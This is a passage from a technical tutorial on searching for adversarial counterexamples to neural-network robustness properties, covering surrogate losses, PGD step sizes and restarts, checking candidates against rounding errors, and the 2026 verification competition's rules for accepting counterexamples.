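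The network predicts the target label whenever that label's probability is above 1/2, and predicts another label whenever it is below 1/C, where C is the number of labels. With two labels these limits coincide, so cross-entropy is as exact as the margin in determining whether the network predicts the target label. With ten labels, cross-entropy values between 0.693 and 2.303 leave this undetermined, and with 1,000 labels the range extends to 6.908.

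An example from Robey and colleagues shows how misleading this range can be. Suppose ten labels have almost equal probabilities at one input, and the target label is narrowly ahead with 0.11. The network classifies this input correctly, but the cross-entropy is 2.21. At another input, the target label has probability 0.49 and a competitor has 0.51, so the input is a counterexample, but its cross-entropy is only 0.71. A search that maximises cross-entropy would choose the first input. As the number of labels grows, cross-entropy at inputs like the first grows without limit, while at the counterexample it stays near log 2.

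The log-sum-exp bound limits how far wrong cross-entropy can go. Setting β = 1 gives

CE = log(1 + exp(−F₁))

so cross-entropy is highest exactly where F₁ is lowest. If a search truly maximised cross-entropy over the region, the margin at its final point would be at most log(C − 1) above the smallest margin in the region. The final point can therefore fail to be a counterexample, when one exists, only if the smallest margin lies between −log(C − 1) and 0. With ten labels, this means that no competitor can get more than about 2.2 ahead anywhere in the region.

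Multiplying all scores by a large constant has the same effect as raising β, so it narrows this range relative to the scores. But it also makes the factor 1 − p_K vanish sooner, so cross-entropy has a different problem when the scores are large than when they are small.

### A counterexample that cross-entropy passes over

Robey and colleagues work through a linear example with two input coordinates and three labels:

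N₁ = −x₂, N₂ = −x₁, N₃ = x₁

The target label is 1 and the search starts at (0, −1). The region contains every point within a Euclidean distance of 0.8 from the start, so it is a disc instead of a box. The table compares the start, the point with the highest cross-entropy, and one of the two points with the lowest margin.

| Input | Scores of labels 1, 2 and 3 | Margin F | Cross-entropy | F₁ | F₁₀ | Ratio R |
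|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, −1), the start | 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 0.551 | 0.31 | 0.93 | 1 |
| (0, −0.2) | 0.2, 0, 0 | 0.2 | 0.970 | −0.49 | 0.13 | 1 |
| (0.57, −0.43) | 0.43, −0.57, 0.57 | −0.13 | 0.920 | −0.41 | −0.13 | −0.12 |

Cross-entropy is higher at (0, −0.2), which the network labels correctly, than at the true counterexample, because it adds up the contributions of both competing labels. At (0, −0.2), both are close behind the target label, and together they contribute more than they do at the counterexample, where one is ahead by 0.13 and the other is behind by 1. Both cross-entropy values lie in the undecided range, which runs from 0.693 to 1.099 for three labels.

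More restarts would not solve this problem, because the disc has no other local maximum of cross-entropy. A search that tests every point it visits might still find a counterexample on its way to (0, −0.2).

The failure depends on details that don't affect whether the property holds. Doubling all the scores leaves every label unchanged but moves the highest cross-entropy to points near (0.48, −0.36) and (−0.48, −0.36), both counterexamples. Replacing the disc with a box of radius 0.8 also removes the failure, because cross-entropy is then highest at two corners where the network gives the wrong label.

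The search can also get stuck here when it minimises the margin, because labels 2 and 3 are tied at the start. If the software splits the gradient evenly between them, the sideways parts cancel and the search stops at (0, −0.2).

### One search for each competing label

In the same example, a search on D₃ alone leads directly to the counterexample at (0.57, −0.43). This works in general because the order of two minimisations doesn't matter:

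min over x of min over j of D_j(x) = min over j of min over x of D_j(x)

The left side is the smallest margin in the region. The right side splits the problem into C − 1 separate problems, each with a fixed competing label. Robey and colleagues state in Proposition 1 that solving all of them and keeping the worst result determines whether the region contains a counterexample. This requires a global solution to each problem, which gradient descent cannot guarantee.

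Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019), in *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing*, had already proposed this kind of search under the name MultiTargeted, where "target" refers to the competing label. They explain its advantage with a linear classifier that has one input coordinate and three labels. The following differences, on the region from −1 to 1, are a case of the same kind:

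D₁ = 1 − 0.8x, D₂ = 1 + 1.2x

To the right of 0, label 1 is the stronger competitor. A margin search that starts there follows D₁ to x = 1, where the margin is still 0.2, and stops. A search that starts to the left of 0 follows D₂ to x = −1 and finds a counterexample with a margin of −0.2. A random start succeeds half the time, so two restarts succeed 75% of the time (1 − 0.5²). Giving each competing label one of the two restarts always succeeds, because a search on D₂ moves left from any starting point. In a more extreme case that Gowal and colleagues draw, the margin search succeeds only 25% of the time with two restarts.

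They then generated a million random linear classifiers with one input coordinate and three labels, drawing all weights and biases from −1 to 1. Where a counterexample existed, ordinary PGD with two restarts found one 96.16% of the time. It always succeeded if both competing labels could overtake the target label somewhere in the region, but only 92.39% of the time if just one could. Running a separate search for each competing label always succeeded. In tests with more labels, ordinary PGD did worse when fewer labels could overtake the target. This result is relevant to robust networks because they tend to have few such labels.

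Their theorem covers any number of input coordinates. If the scores are linear throughout a convex region, C − 1 restarts, each using a different competing label, are enough to find the worst point. Each search finds a global minimum because every local minimum of a linear function on a convex region is global. The margin, however, is the smallest of several linear functions and can have several local minima, like the ones at −1 and 1 in the example.

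The guarantee fails for deep networks because D_j is no longer linear and can have local minima. Gowal and colleagues describe the same obstacle in terms of the set of score vectors that inputs in the region can produce. This set is convex if the network is linear on a convex region, but otherwise it need not be. They also show that with a non-convex input region, either method can be better even for a linear classifier. In one of their drawings, the search succeeds from more starting points when it uses the margin, but a slight shift of the input gives the pairwise differences the advantage.

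Gowal and colleagues' results on trained networks fit this explanation. With equal numbers of gradient evaluations, separate searches for each label left 44.05% robust accuracy on one CIFAR-10 network and 53.07% on another, while the best ordinary PGD they could tune left 44.51% and 53.70%. On an MNIST network the order was reversed, with 88.43% for the separate searches and 88.21% for ordinary PGD. They compared the gradients at many points near test images and found that the CIFAR-10 networks were nearly linear there, while the MNIST network was not. A strongly curved network needs many restarts, and dividing them among nine labels leaves fewer for each.

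The choice of function can change whether one network looks more robust than another. Under ordinary PGD, an ImageNet network with extra denoising layers appeared more robust than a similar one without them, but the two were about equal under separate searches.

Running C − 1 searches takes a lot of computation when there are many labels. Gowal and colleagues suggest trying only the competitors with the highest scores. On three of their four CIFAR-10 networks, trying just two competitors clearly beat ordinary PGD with the same amount of computation. This shortcut gives up the guarantee for linear networks, because the only label that can overtake the correct one may be one whose score starts far below it.

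Robey and colleagues compared their own version, BETA, with AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks, on nine leading CIFAR-10 networks. BETA ran 30 steps for each competing label with no extra restarts, while AutoAttack used 100 steps and, by their account, five restarts. BETA was 5.11 times faster on average. Its robust accuracies were only 0.03 to 0.17 percentage points higher, meaning it found counterexamples for about 3 to 17 fewer images in a test set of 10,000.

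This result supports searching separately for each competing label more than BETA in particular. One of AutoAttack's components also fixes one competing label at a time, and when Robey and colleagues ran it alone for 30 steps, it matched or slightly beat BETA on all nine networks. The ranking was less stable on networks they trained themselves. For one trained with PGD, robust accuracy was 43.64% under ten steps of BETA and 45.91% under 40 steps of ordinary PGD. At the end of the same training run, it was 40.21% under BETA and 39.45% under PGD.

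### Removing the scale of the scores

Since multiplying all scores by a positive constant changes no label, it should ideally have no effect on the search either. AutoAttack's developers, Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, designed the difference-of-logits ratio for this purpose:

R = F / (s₁ − s₃)

A constant added to all scores cancels in both differences, and a constant multiplying all scores cancels in the division. The denominator is positive unless the top three scores are equal, so R has the same sign as the margin. When the network outputs the target label, R lies between 0 and 1.

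The division changes which correctly labelled points look closest to a violation. Scores of 5, 4 and 3 give a margin of 1 and a ratio of 0.5. Scores of 7, 5.5 and 3 give a larger margin, 1.5, but a smaller ratio, 0.375. The search can therefore reduce the ratio by lowering the third score, which does not help the second overtake the first. The ratio R also equals 1 whenever the second and third scores are tied, however small the margin is, as at the first two points in the table above.

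A search with a fixed competing label j needs a different denominator. If label j is in third place, D_j/(s₁ − s₃) is exactly 1 and has no gradient. Croce and Hein therefore use

R_j = D_j / (s₁ − (s₃ + s₄)/2)

which requires at least four labels. R itself requires three.

A comparison on 43 networks, using a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, gave an average robust accuracy of 54.00% with cross-entropy, 49.46% with the margin and 48.53% with R. On individual networks, robust accuracy was up to 21 percentage points higher with the margin than with R, meaning the search missed more counterexamples, and never more than 5 points lower. R's main advantage is therefore that its worst failures are less severe. AutoAttack runs the search once with cross-entropy and once with R_j for each of nine competing labels. It also runs two attacks of other kinds, one of which uses no gradients.

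Le and colleagues more recently found the same ranking using the same version of PGD. They attacked one network for each of three image datasets. Robust accuracy was 58.39%, 33.55% and 29.36% with cross-entropy, and 57.61%, 28.85% and 27.34% with the ratio.

Another remedy keeps cross-entropy but rescales the scores before every step. An earlier loss, MIFPE, divides them by the current gap between the top two scores, treating the gap as a constant when it computes the gradient. The top score is then always exactly 1 above the second, so the top label's probability cannot round to 1. Yu and colleagues' new loss, T-MIFPE, sets the gap to a value t instead. It recomputes t at each step to maximise the factor in front of the most important part of the gradient, so that rounding errors are small in comparison. With two labels and a correctly classified input, this gives t ≈ 1.28.

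The table shows part of their comparison. Each row gives the method that produced the network, and each figure is a robust accuracy in percent. Every search took 100 steps except AutoAttack, which used at least 4,900.

| Network | Cross-entropy | Margin | Ratio R | MIFPE | T-MIFPE | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural level sets, CIFAR-10 | 79.12 | 40.07 | 45.10 | 40.15 | 40.12 | 39.77 |
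| Adversarial weight perturbation, CIFAR-10 | 63.18 | 60.51 | 60.60 | 60.10 | 60.09 | 60.04 |
| MMA training, CIFAR-10 | 47.69 | 48.66 | 48.69 | 47.24 | 47.05 | 39.76 |
| TRADES, MNIST | 93.69 | 93.88 | 94.49 | 93.63 | 93.62 | 92.71 |
| Fast adversarial training, MNIST | 86.82 | 86.96 | 87.42 | 86.60 | 86.59 | 82.93 |

Rescaled cross-entropy is a strong default for a single short search, and on most of the CIFAR-10 networks it came within 0.4 points of AutoAttack. Choosing t carefully gives almost no improvement over setting it to 1. No function is best everywhere, since the margin and R were both worse than plain cross-entropy on all five MNIST networks in the full comparison. On the MMA-trained network, the search missed at least seven points' worth of the counterexamples AutoAttack found, whichever function it minimised, so changing the loss alone is not always enough.

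Yu and colleagues attribute the weakness of plain cross-entropy to rounding errors. That is plausible for the first row, because Croce and Hein restored a failed cross-entropy search on a CIFAR-10 network just by dividing its scores by a constant. The evidence is less clear for the smaller differences in the other rows. Rescaling the scores by c changes the gradient's direction in the same way as setting β = c in the log-sum-exp margin. As the gap between the scores closes, c grows and the search concentrates on the strongest competitor. MIFPE may therefore do better because it weights the competitors differently, rather than because it reduces rounding errors. Running plain cross-entropy in double precision would help separate the two explanations.

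### Automatically designed losses

AutoLoss-AR, a method by Xia and colleagues, generates surrogates automatically. It builds formulas from the scores, the target label, the constants 0 and 1, and twelve operations such as addition, exponential, maximum and softmax. It starts with 100 random formulas and rates each by how many of 1,000 images the network misclassifies after a ten-step PGD search using that formula. Over 50 generations, it keeps the better formulas, recombines them and changes parts at random.

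The best formula for each of ten networks lowered robust accuracy by 0.2 to 1.6 percentage points more than the best standard loss did. Xia and colleagues also simplified five of the formulas and tested them on seven networks that the program had not used, where the improvement was 0.8 to 2.4 points. Tuning a loss on the network under test is legitimate here because anyone can check the resulting counterexamples directly.

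One of the simplified formulas, which the search maximises, is

Σ exp(10·p_j / p_max)

where the sum runs over all labels and p_max is the highest probability. The target label does not appear in it. The formula simply rewards inputs at which all the labels are almost equally likely. From a correctly labelled start, moving towards such inputs brings the competitors closer to the target label, and one of them may overtake it. But the formula's highest value is at a tie between all the labels, so a confident counterexample scores worse than a correctly labelled input where the network is unsure.

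In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) call a loss consistent if higher values always mean a stronger attack. With an inconsistent loss, even a perfect optimiser can fail. They broke thirteen published defences, and the need for a consistent loss came up in five of them.

The formula's success is compatible with this advice. Xia and colleagues measured how many counterexamples PGD found in a limited number of steps, and on many networks an inconsistent loss can lead PGD to counterexamples faster. The inconsistency does not matter if the search finds a counterexample, but if it finds none, the loss itself may be the reason, and more steps or restarts may not help. It is therefore sensible to start with whichever loss works fastest and spend the remaining time on the margin or the pairwise differences.

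Even the margin is exact only for deciding whether one region contains a counterexample. Surrogates can also be used to rank networks by their average worst-case loss, but Le and colleagues prove that this ranking always agrees with robust accuracy only if the loss is essentially the classification error. With cross-entropy, the margin or R as the loss, a network with perfect robust accuracy can rank below one whose robust accuracy is close to zero.

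A network can have a higher average margin than another and still fail in more regions. Suppose one network has a smallest margin of 0.01 in each of 100 regions, so it has no counterexamples. Another has a smallest margin of −0.01 in 99 regions and 1,000 in the last. Its average is 9.99, far above the first network's 0.01, but it has counterexamples in 99 regions. Le and colleagues also found pairs of trained CIFAR-10 networks in which the network with the lower cross-entropy had the higher classification error. Counting the regions with counterexamples is therefore a better way to compare networks than averaging the surrogate's values.

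### Properties that combine several conditions

A specification can require more than a single label. It might accept either of two labels, or require one output to stay within limits whenever another is high. The margin extends to such properties through four rules:

- the comparison a > b has the value a − b
- "A and B" has the value min(A, B)
- "A or B" has the value max(A, B)
- "not A" has the value −A

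The resulting value is positive where the property holds, negative where it fails, and zero in the borderline case. The ordinary margin uses "and" to join one comparison for each competing label. Some papers maximise the violation instead, which reverses all the signs, so "and" becomes max and "or" becomes min.

Dankworth and Schwalbe (2025), in *Attack logics, not outputs*, propose attacks on rules such as "if a sign is red and octagonal, it is a stop sign". They attach small linear classifiers to a network's hidden layers to detect the colour red and octagonal shapes, then search for an input that breaks the rule. If r, o and s are positive when the network detects red, an octagon and a stop sign respectively, the search minimises max(−r, −o, s), which is negative only when the network detects red and an octagon but no stop sign. This is a position paper, and the benefits it proposes for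 training are still hypotheses.

Dankworth and Schwalbe work with truth values between 0 and 1 and list three ways to compute "and": the minimum, the product, and max(0, a + b − 1). Only the minimum preserves a threshold of one half. Two conditions with truth values of 0.7 both count as true, but their product is 0.49, which counts as false. The last formula is also flat at 0 wherever a + b ≤ 1.

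"And" and "or" require different searches. An input refutes "A and B" if either one fails there, so the search can try each separately, as it can with competing labels. An input refutes "A or B" only if both fail there. In the disc example above, the property that label 1 never comes last has the value max(D₂, D₃). Separate searches could bring D₂ down to −0.13 at one point and D₃ down to −0.13 at another, but neither point would be a counterexample. The minimum of max(D₂, D₃) is 0.2, at (0, −0.2), so the property holds.

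Any combination of "and", "or" and "not" can be rewritten as a list of "or" clauses joined by "and". An input that violates one clause refutes the whole property, so each clause can have its own search, which minimises the largest value in the clause. The gradient then follows only the condition with the largest value, and the search may zigzag if two conditions alternate as the largest. The search can instead minimise Σ max(A_i, 0), where A_i is the value of condition i. This sum is zero only if every condition in the clause has a value of zero or less, and its gradient includes every condition that still holds.

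A network can compute these combinations because max(a, b) = b + max(a − b, 0) and min(a, b) = b − max(b − a, 0). A few extra ReLU layers after the original output can therefore compute the value of the whole property as a single score. Adding a second score fixed at 0 gives a two-label classifier whose margin is the value of the property. DNNF, a tool for refuting properties of neural networks, uses this kind of reduction to turn general properties into robustness problems that existing attacks can search. With only two labels, cross-entropy is exact again, but the ratio R is undefined.

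The conditions in a specification may use different units. For example, one may involve a steering angle in degrees and another a difference between scores. Multiplying one condition by a positive constant never changes whether the property holds, but it can change which condition is the smallest or largest, and so which gradient the search follows. Dividing each condition by its typical size near the starting point prevents the choice of units from determining which gradient is used.

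## Running the search and checking what it finds

To minimise the function, the user must choose where the search starts, how far each step goes and when to stop. These settings can determine whether the search finds an existing counterexample. Gowal and colleagues note that researchers often reuse one set of parameters for every network and change at most the number of steps.

### The procedure

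For a box-shaped region around an image a, with pixel values from 0 to 1, PGD runs as follows.

1. Write down the lowest and highest allowed value of each pixel, max(aᵢ − ε, 0) and min(aᵢ + ε, 1).
2. Choose a starting point in the region and compute its margin. If the margin is zero or lower, go to step 8.
3. Compute the gradient of the chosen function at the current point.
4. Turn the gradient into a step with the sign, normalised or Adam rule.
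5. Take the step and project the new point back into the region.
6. Compute the original network's margin there and keep the point if its margin is the lowest so far. If the margin is zero or lower, go to step 8. Otherwise return to step 3, until the run has used up its K steps.
7. Restart from step 2 with a new starting point, until the budget runs out.
8. Check the candidate and save it.

Testing the margin at every step adds almost no computation, because computing the gradient already requires the scores. Without these tests, a search can reach a counterexample and then move away from it unnoticed. A second small example is the margin |x − 0.335| − 0.01 on the region from 0 to 1, which two ReLU units can compute. Its counterexamples lie between 0.325 and 0.345. A search that starts at 0.03 and takes sign steps of 0.1 reaches a counterexample at 0.33 on its third step, moves on to 0.43,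 and then alternates between the two. After ten steps it is at 0.43, where the margin is 0.085, so a program that tests only the final point finds no counterexample.

### From a gradient to a step

The next table compares four step rules on the margin F(x) = 1 − 3·ReLU(x − 1) from the earlier sections. The region runs from −1 to 2, and α is 0.1. The search starts at x = 1.2, where the margin is 0.4. The last column shows the results after dividing all the network's scores by 100, which changes no label.

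| Rule | Change in coordinate i | New point and margin | New point with scores divided by 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | −α·gᵢ | 1.5, margin −0.5 | 1.203 |
| Sign | −α·sign(gᵢ) | 1.3, margin 0.1 | 1.3 |
| Normalised | −α·gᵢ / ‖g‖ | 1.3, margin 0.1 | 1.3 |
| Adam | −α·mᵢ / (√vᵢ + 10⁻⁸) | 1.3, margin 0.1 | 1.3 |

The plain step moves 0.3 and finds a counterexample at once, but only because the slope is steep. With the smaller scores, it moves 0.003 at a time and needs 45 steps. In both cases, the other rules reach a counterexample at 1.4 on their second step, so one value of α can work for networks with very different scores.

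The sign rule moves every coordinate with a nonzero gradient equally far, which suits a box. The normalised rule divides the gradient by its Euclidean length, which keeps the relative sizes of its coordinates and suits a region defined by Euclidean distance. Its step size α has to grow with the number of coordinates, because on an image with 784 equally important pixels, each pixel moves only α/28.

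Adam is a common optimiser for training networks. In the table, m is a running average of recent gradients and v is a running average of their squares. A coordinate whose gradient stays the same moves by about α at each step, while one whose gradient keeps changing sign moves much less. Gowal and colleagues found that Adam gave the most consistent results and was less sensitive to the step size.

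They also found that the sign rule was sometimes more efficient, for example on networks with saturating activations such as the sigmoid. One likely reason is the small constant in Adam's denominator, usually 10⁻⁸. If the gradient is 10⁻⁹, this constant shrinks Adam's step to about α/11, while the sign rule still takes a full step of α.

The step size can also be chosen to reach the boundary between labels directly. In *DASH*, Pal, Medeiros and colleagues (2026) look for the smallest change to an input, such as a loan application, that alters a network's decision. When they measure a change by its largest coordinate, they divide the remaining gap in score by Σ|gᵢ| and move every coordinate that far in the direction of the sign step. In the example, a gap of 0.4 and a slope of 3 give a step of about 0.133, from 1.2 to 4/3, where the margin is zero. The rule is exact whenever the path stays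 within one linear region. Because rounding can turn a tie either way, they can instead target a slightly negative margin. A target of −0.1 moves the input from 1.2 to about 1.367.

### Fixed, shrinking and adaptive steps

A fixed step can be too long for a narrow set of counterexamples. In the second example, a search that starts at 0 and takes sign steps of 0.1 visits 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, then alternates between 0.3 and 0.4 forever, jumping over every counterexample. If the step drops to 0.01 when the search is at 0.4, it reaches a counterexample at 0.34 six steps later. Starting with steps of 0.01 would also work, but would take 33 steps instead of ten.

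The sign rule with cross-entropy and a fixed step of about ε/10 was a popular choice in 2019. Gowal and colleagues found these settings suboptimal on every network they had tested over the previous year. They usually started with Adam, the margin in place of cross-entropy, and a step of 0.1, which they divided by ten halfway through the run and again three quarters of the way through. They stress that these values need tuning for each network.

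If pixels run from 0 to 1, a step of 0.1 exceeds the width of the box for a CIFAR-10 region with ε = 8/255, or about 0.031, so the early steps move most coordinates from one side of the box to the other. These jumps are useful on a nearly linear network because a linear function has its minimum at a corner of the box. The later steps, of about a third and a thirtieth of ε, search more finely.

AutoAttack removed the need to choose a schedule. In *AutoAttack*, the notes that accompany their code, Croce and Hein (2020) call their method a "step size-free version of PGD" and fix all its settings. The search begins with a step of 2ε, the full width of the box, and checks its progress at set checkpoints. If fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last checkpoint improved the objective, it halves the step and returns to the best point so far. It does the same if the step size did not change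 at the last checkpoint and the best value has not improved since. In the second example, only every other step between 0.3 and 0.4 lowers the margin, so the three-quarters rule would halve the step.

An adaptive schedule is a sensible default for someone testing many different networks. A hand-tuned one may still do better on a single network.

### Staying inside the region

For a box, projection clips each coordinate separately, and pixel limits only make the box smaller. Projection onto a Euclidean ball instead shrinks the whole change until its length is at most ε. If pixel limits also apply, the program can shrink the change and clip the pixels in either order. The result is inside the allowed region as long as the original image respects the pixel limits, but it isn't always the nearest allowed point.

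Some inputs have constraints that a box cannot express. For example, a loan application can list only one type of employment, and the applicant's age can't go down. Pal and colleagues enforce such constraints on every point before the network evaluates it. Many other methods for this task add a penalty to the objective for violating constraints, so they can return an input that still violates one.

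A search may also benefit from temporarily leaving the allowed region. *Efficient Robustness Evaluation via Constraint Relaxation* proposes widening the region for part of the attack, as an alternative to AutoAttack that needs less computation. A point outside the original region is not a counterexample, so the search must return to that region before reporting one.

### Where to start

The original input is the simplest starting point and makes a run easy to repeat. But it can lie exactly on a kink or a tie, where the gradient may be useless. A second run from there with the same settings also adds nothing. A random point in the region almost always avoids both problems.

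The ends of the region are also worth testing. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2026) describes FaVeX, a tool that finds which pixels can affect a classifier's decision. It runs a long series of robustness checks, and each region often differs from the previous one by a single extra pixel that may change. FaVeX first runs one ten-step search from a random point. If that finds no counterexample, it fixes the other pixels at the values where the previous search ended and varies only the new one. It then starts 128 runs in parallel, including one from each end of the new pixel's range.

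In the first example, the margin is −2 at x = 2, the upper end of the region, so a search that starts by testing both ends finds a counterexample before taking a gradient step. The two ends are the only corners when there is one free coordinate. A box with 784 free pixels has 2⁷⁸⁴ corners, and the darkest and brightest allowed images are only two of them.

Starting where an earlier search ended made FaVeX much faster. On networks with 20 hidden units, it computed explanations up to 13 times faster than the older algorithms in the comparison, and De Palma and colleagues attribute most of the gain to this restricted search. Because the search explores only a thin slice of the region, it doesn't replace random starts on a new problem, but it makes sense when the previous region was almost the same.

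### How many restarts

The first example has a nonzero slope only between 1 and 2, which is a third of the region. A search that starts there reaches a counterexample, and one that starts to the left of 1 never moves. A uniform random start therefore succeeds one time in three, and k independent restarts succeed with probability

1 − (2/3)ᵏ

This gives 56% for two restarts, 87% for five and 98.8% for eleven. Twelve are the fewest that reach 99%.

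Testing random points without gradient steps would work nearly as well here. Counterexamples fill two ninths of the region, so 19 random points have a 99% chance of including one. Gradient steps only raise the share of starting points that succeed from two ninths to a third. In high dimensions, gradient steps can help far more, because counterexamples may fill a tiny fraction of the region while many starting points lead to them.

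If each restart succeeds with probability p, the number of restarts needed for a 99% chance of at least one success is the smallest k with (1 − p)ᵏ ≤ 0.01. For small p, this is about 4.6/p.

| Chance of success per restart | Restarts needed for 99% |
|---|---|
| 1/3 | 12 |
| 10% | 44 |
| 1% | 459 |
| 0.1% | 4,603 |

The same formula gives a likely upper bound on p after a series of failures. If p were above 4.6%, 64 restarts would include at least one success more than 95% of the time. After 64 failures, p is therefore probably below 4.6%. This bound is only weak evidence about whether a counterexample exists, because p can be zero on a network that has one. The calculation assumes independent random starts, so rerunning the same random seed doesn't count as another restart.

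### Dividing the budget

Gowal and colleagues would always increase both the number of steps and restarts if computing time were unlimited. When computing time is fixed, they found no clear rule for balancing the two. They suggest tuning the optimiser, the loss and the step size with a single restart, then using the remaining time for more restarts.

With a budget of twelve sign steps of 0.1 on the first example, one run of twelve steps succeeds 33% of the time, three runs of four steps succeed 70% of the time, and twelve runs of one step succeed 97% of the time. Short runs do better here because the slope is short and many starting points are already at or near a counterexample. On a large network, the path to a counterexample may be long and curved, so a one-step search would usually stop too early. A run needs at least enough steps to cross the box, which takes 20 steps of ε/10.

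Restarts also suit graphics processors, which can evaluate many starting points as one batch, whereas the steps of a single run have to happen one after another. Until the batch fills the processor, adding a restart increases the waiting time less than extending a run by the same number of steps.

Searching against each competing label separately, for the reasons given in the previous section, means dividing the restarts among them. With ten labels, 64 restarts allow seven for each of the nine competitors. With 1,000 labels, 64 restarts cannot cover all 999 competitors even once. One practical order is to try the few highest-scoring competitors first, then the others if time remains. This finds the easy counterexamples early and can still reach the unlikely labels.

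Recent tools differ greatly in how much searching they do. SecML-Torch's *Restarts and Ensembles*, a tutorial for an attack library, uses 20 steps of size 1/255 in a region with ε = 4/255. MathWorks' *networkVerificationOptions* documents the default settings for running α,β-CROWN, the verifier that won the 2026 competition, from MATLAB. Ladner and colleagues report that the designers of a competition benchmark for vision transformers, a type of image classifier, used a much larger search to remove properties that PGD could refute.

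| Search | Steps per run | Runs | Gradient evaluations at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| FaVeX, first attempt | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| SecML-Torch, single run | 20 | 1 | 20 |
| FaVeX, parallel runs | 10 | 128 | 1,280 |
| α,β-CROWN defaults in MATLAB | 100 | 64 | 6,400 |
| Filter for the vision-transformer benchmark | 100 | 1,000 | 100,000 |

The single run in the tutorial already makes the network misclassify every test image, so restarts could not find any more. This is a good reason to begin with a search that uses little compute and run a larger one only on the regions where the first finds no counterexample. FaVeX does this, and its verifier later adds repeated 500-step searches while it attempts a proof.

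The α,β-CROWN defaults begin with a step of one eighth of the box's width, or ε/4, and multiply it by 0.99 after each step. The hundredth step is about 0.09ε. A coordinate that moved by the full step size each time would travel about eight times the width of the box over a full run. With these settings, the search explores widely but ends with larger steps than under the schedule of Gowal and colleagues, where the last steps are a hundred times smaller than the first. By default, the search runs before any attempt at a proof and stops as soon as it finds a counterexample.

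MathWorks also gives an example with 20 images of handwritten digits, where each pixel may change by up to 0.01. With 100 restarts and a quick proof method, the tool refutes robustness for 13 images, proves it for four and leaves three undecided.

### Checking a candidate

A candidate needs a separate check, preferably by a program that shares no code with the search. The program loads the saved input, confirms that it lies in the region and runs the original network on it.

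The search may have used a different version of the network. The smoothed example in an earlier section had a negative margin at x = 0.08, where the true margin is 1. Running the network in training mode can have the same effect, because dropout then switches off random units and batch normalisation uses different averages. The check therefore has to run the network in the mode that people will use. Conversion to another file format can also change the scores slightly, so if the property concerns the converted network, the check has to use that one.

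The best way to check that a point lies in a box is to compare each coordinate with stored lower and upper limits. Computing the limits can also introduce an error. In double precision, 0.2 + 0.1 gives 0.30000000000000004, so a program that clips a pixel to this value puts it just above a specified limit of 0.3.

Saving an image in an ordinary format rounds every pixel to one of 256 levels. If the original image already uses these levels and ε is a whole number of levels, rounding cannot take a pixel out of the box. But Gowal and colleagues tested one CIFAR-10 network with ε = 0.031, which is 7.9 levels. A pixel at its limit then rounds to a change of eight levels, or 0.0314, and leaves the box. Rounding towards the original image avoids this but can undo the misclassification, so the network has to run again on the rounded image.

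Rounding an input when saving it to a text file can cause a similar problem. In the first example, 4/3 is a counterexample because the margin there is exactly zero. If the file lists it as 1.333, the margin is 0.001 and the saved input is not a counterexample. Nine significant digits are enough to recover any single-precision number exactly, and 17 are enough for double precision.

Euclidean regions need more care because the program has to compute a length, and rounding can make the result too small. In *Getting A-Round Guarantees* (2022), Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein exploited such errors to find misclassified inputs within distances that verification programs had certified as safe. With lengths computed in ordinary floating-point arithmetic, their attack succeeded on more than half of the random linear classifiers they tried and on up to 15% of inputs for a network trained on MNIST.

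Jin and colleagues succeeded less often, but still sometimes, when they required a guaranteed upper bound on the perturbation's length. They compute this bound with interval arithmetic, which rounds the lower end of every result down and the upper end up, so that the exact value always lies in between. A checker can safely accept a candidate if this upper bound is at most ε. Jin and colleagues warn against just subtracting a small constant from the certified radius, because the rounding error grows with the number of features and operations. They could still attack some radii after subtracting 0.1.

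A candidate can pass all these checks and still be of little use. Afzal, Gupta and Akshay (2025) point out that a domain expert may not consider a counterexample genuine even if it satisfies the specification. This can happen when ε is too large, as in the earlier example of a 3 whose region contains real 8s.

### Margins close to zero

The point 4/3 also shows that rounding can change the result at a tie. Neither single nor double precision can store 4/3 exactly. The nearest single-precision number is slightly above it and has a margin of about −1.2 × 10⁻⁷, so it is a counterexample. The nearest double-precision number is slightly below it and has a margin of about 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁶, so it is not, although both numbers would print as 1.33333.

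In a large network, the scores also carry rounding errors. Each score is a sum of many products, and the order of addition affects the result. In double precision, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 comes out slightly larger than 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3). Two libraries, or a CPU and a GPU, may add the same numbers in different orders and get different signs for a tiny margin.

The easiest fix is to keep searching for a few steps after the first success, until the margin is well below zero. In the first example, a candidate at 1.334 has a margin of −0.002, and one more sign step of 0.1 lowers it to −0.302. If the search can't get the margin far below zero, interval arithmetic applied to the whole network gives a range that contains the exact margin. The candidate is certain to be a counterexample if that whole range is at or below zero.

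Searching for the smallest possible change produces counterexamples with margins close to zero. DASH can finish by bisection, which repeatedly halves the distance between an input with the old decision and one with the new decision. In the first example, six halvings between 0 and 2 give a counterexample at 1.34375 with a margin of only −0.03, and further halvings bring the margin closer to zero. Pal and colleagues accept the refined point only after testing it again. Keeping the earlier counterexample as well is sensible, because rounding is less likely to change the sign of a larger negative margin.

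### The competition's rules

The 2026 verification competition had to settle these questions for 13 tools. Ladner and colleagues explain that earlier editions accepted counterexamples that exceeded the specification's limits by a small tolerance. This allowed for rounding errors, but it also enlarged the input region, which changed the problem being verified.

Suppose the region in the first example runs from −1 to 1.3333. The smallest margin is 0.0001, so the property holds. With a tolerance of 0.0001 on the input, a tool could submit 1.3334 as a counterexample, since the margin there is −0.0002. Another tool could correctly prove the original property, and the judges would have had to accept both answers, even though they contradict each other.

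The 2026 rules therefore allow no tolerance on the input. The organisers ignore any scores that a tool submits and recompute them from the input, using fixed versions of ONNX Runtime (a program for running networks) and the software around it. The result falls into one of three classes, which the table illustrates with the region from −1 to 2.

| Submitted input | In the region? | Margin | Class |
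|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | yes | −0.5 | correct |
| 1.33331 | yes | 0.00007 | correct with tolerance |
| 1.33 | yes | 0.01 | incorrect |
| 2.00001 | no | −2.00003 | incorrect |

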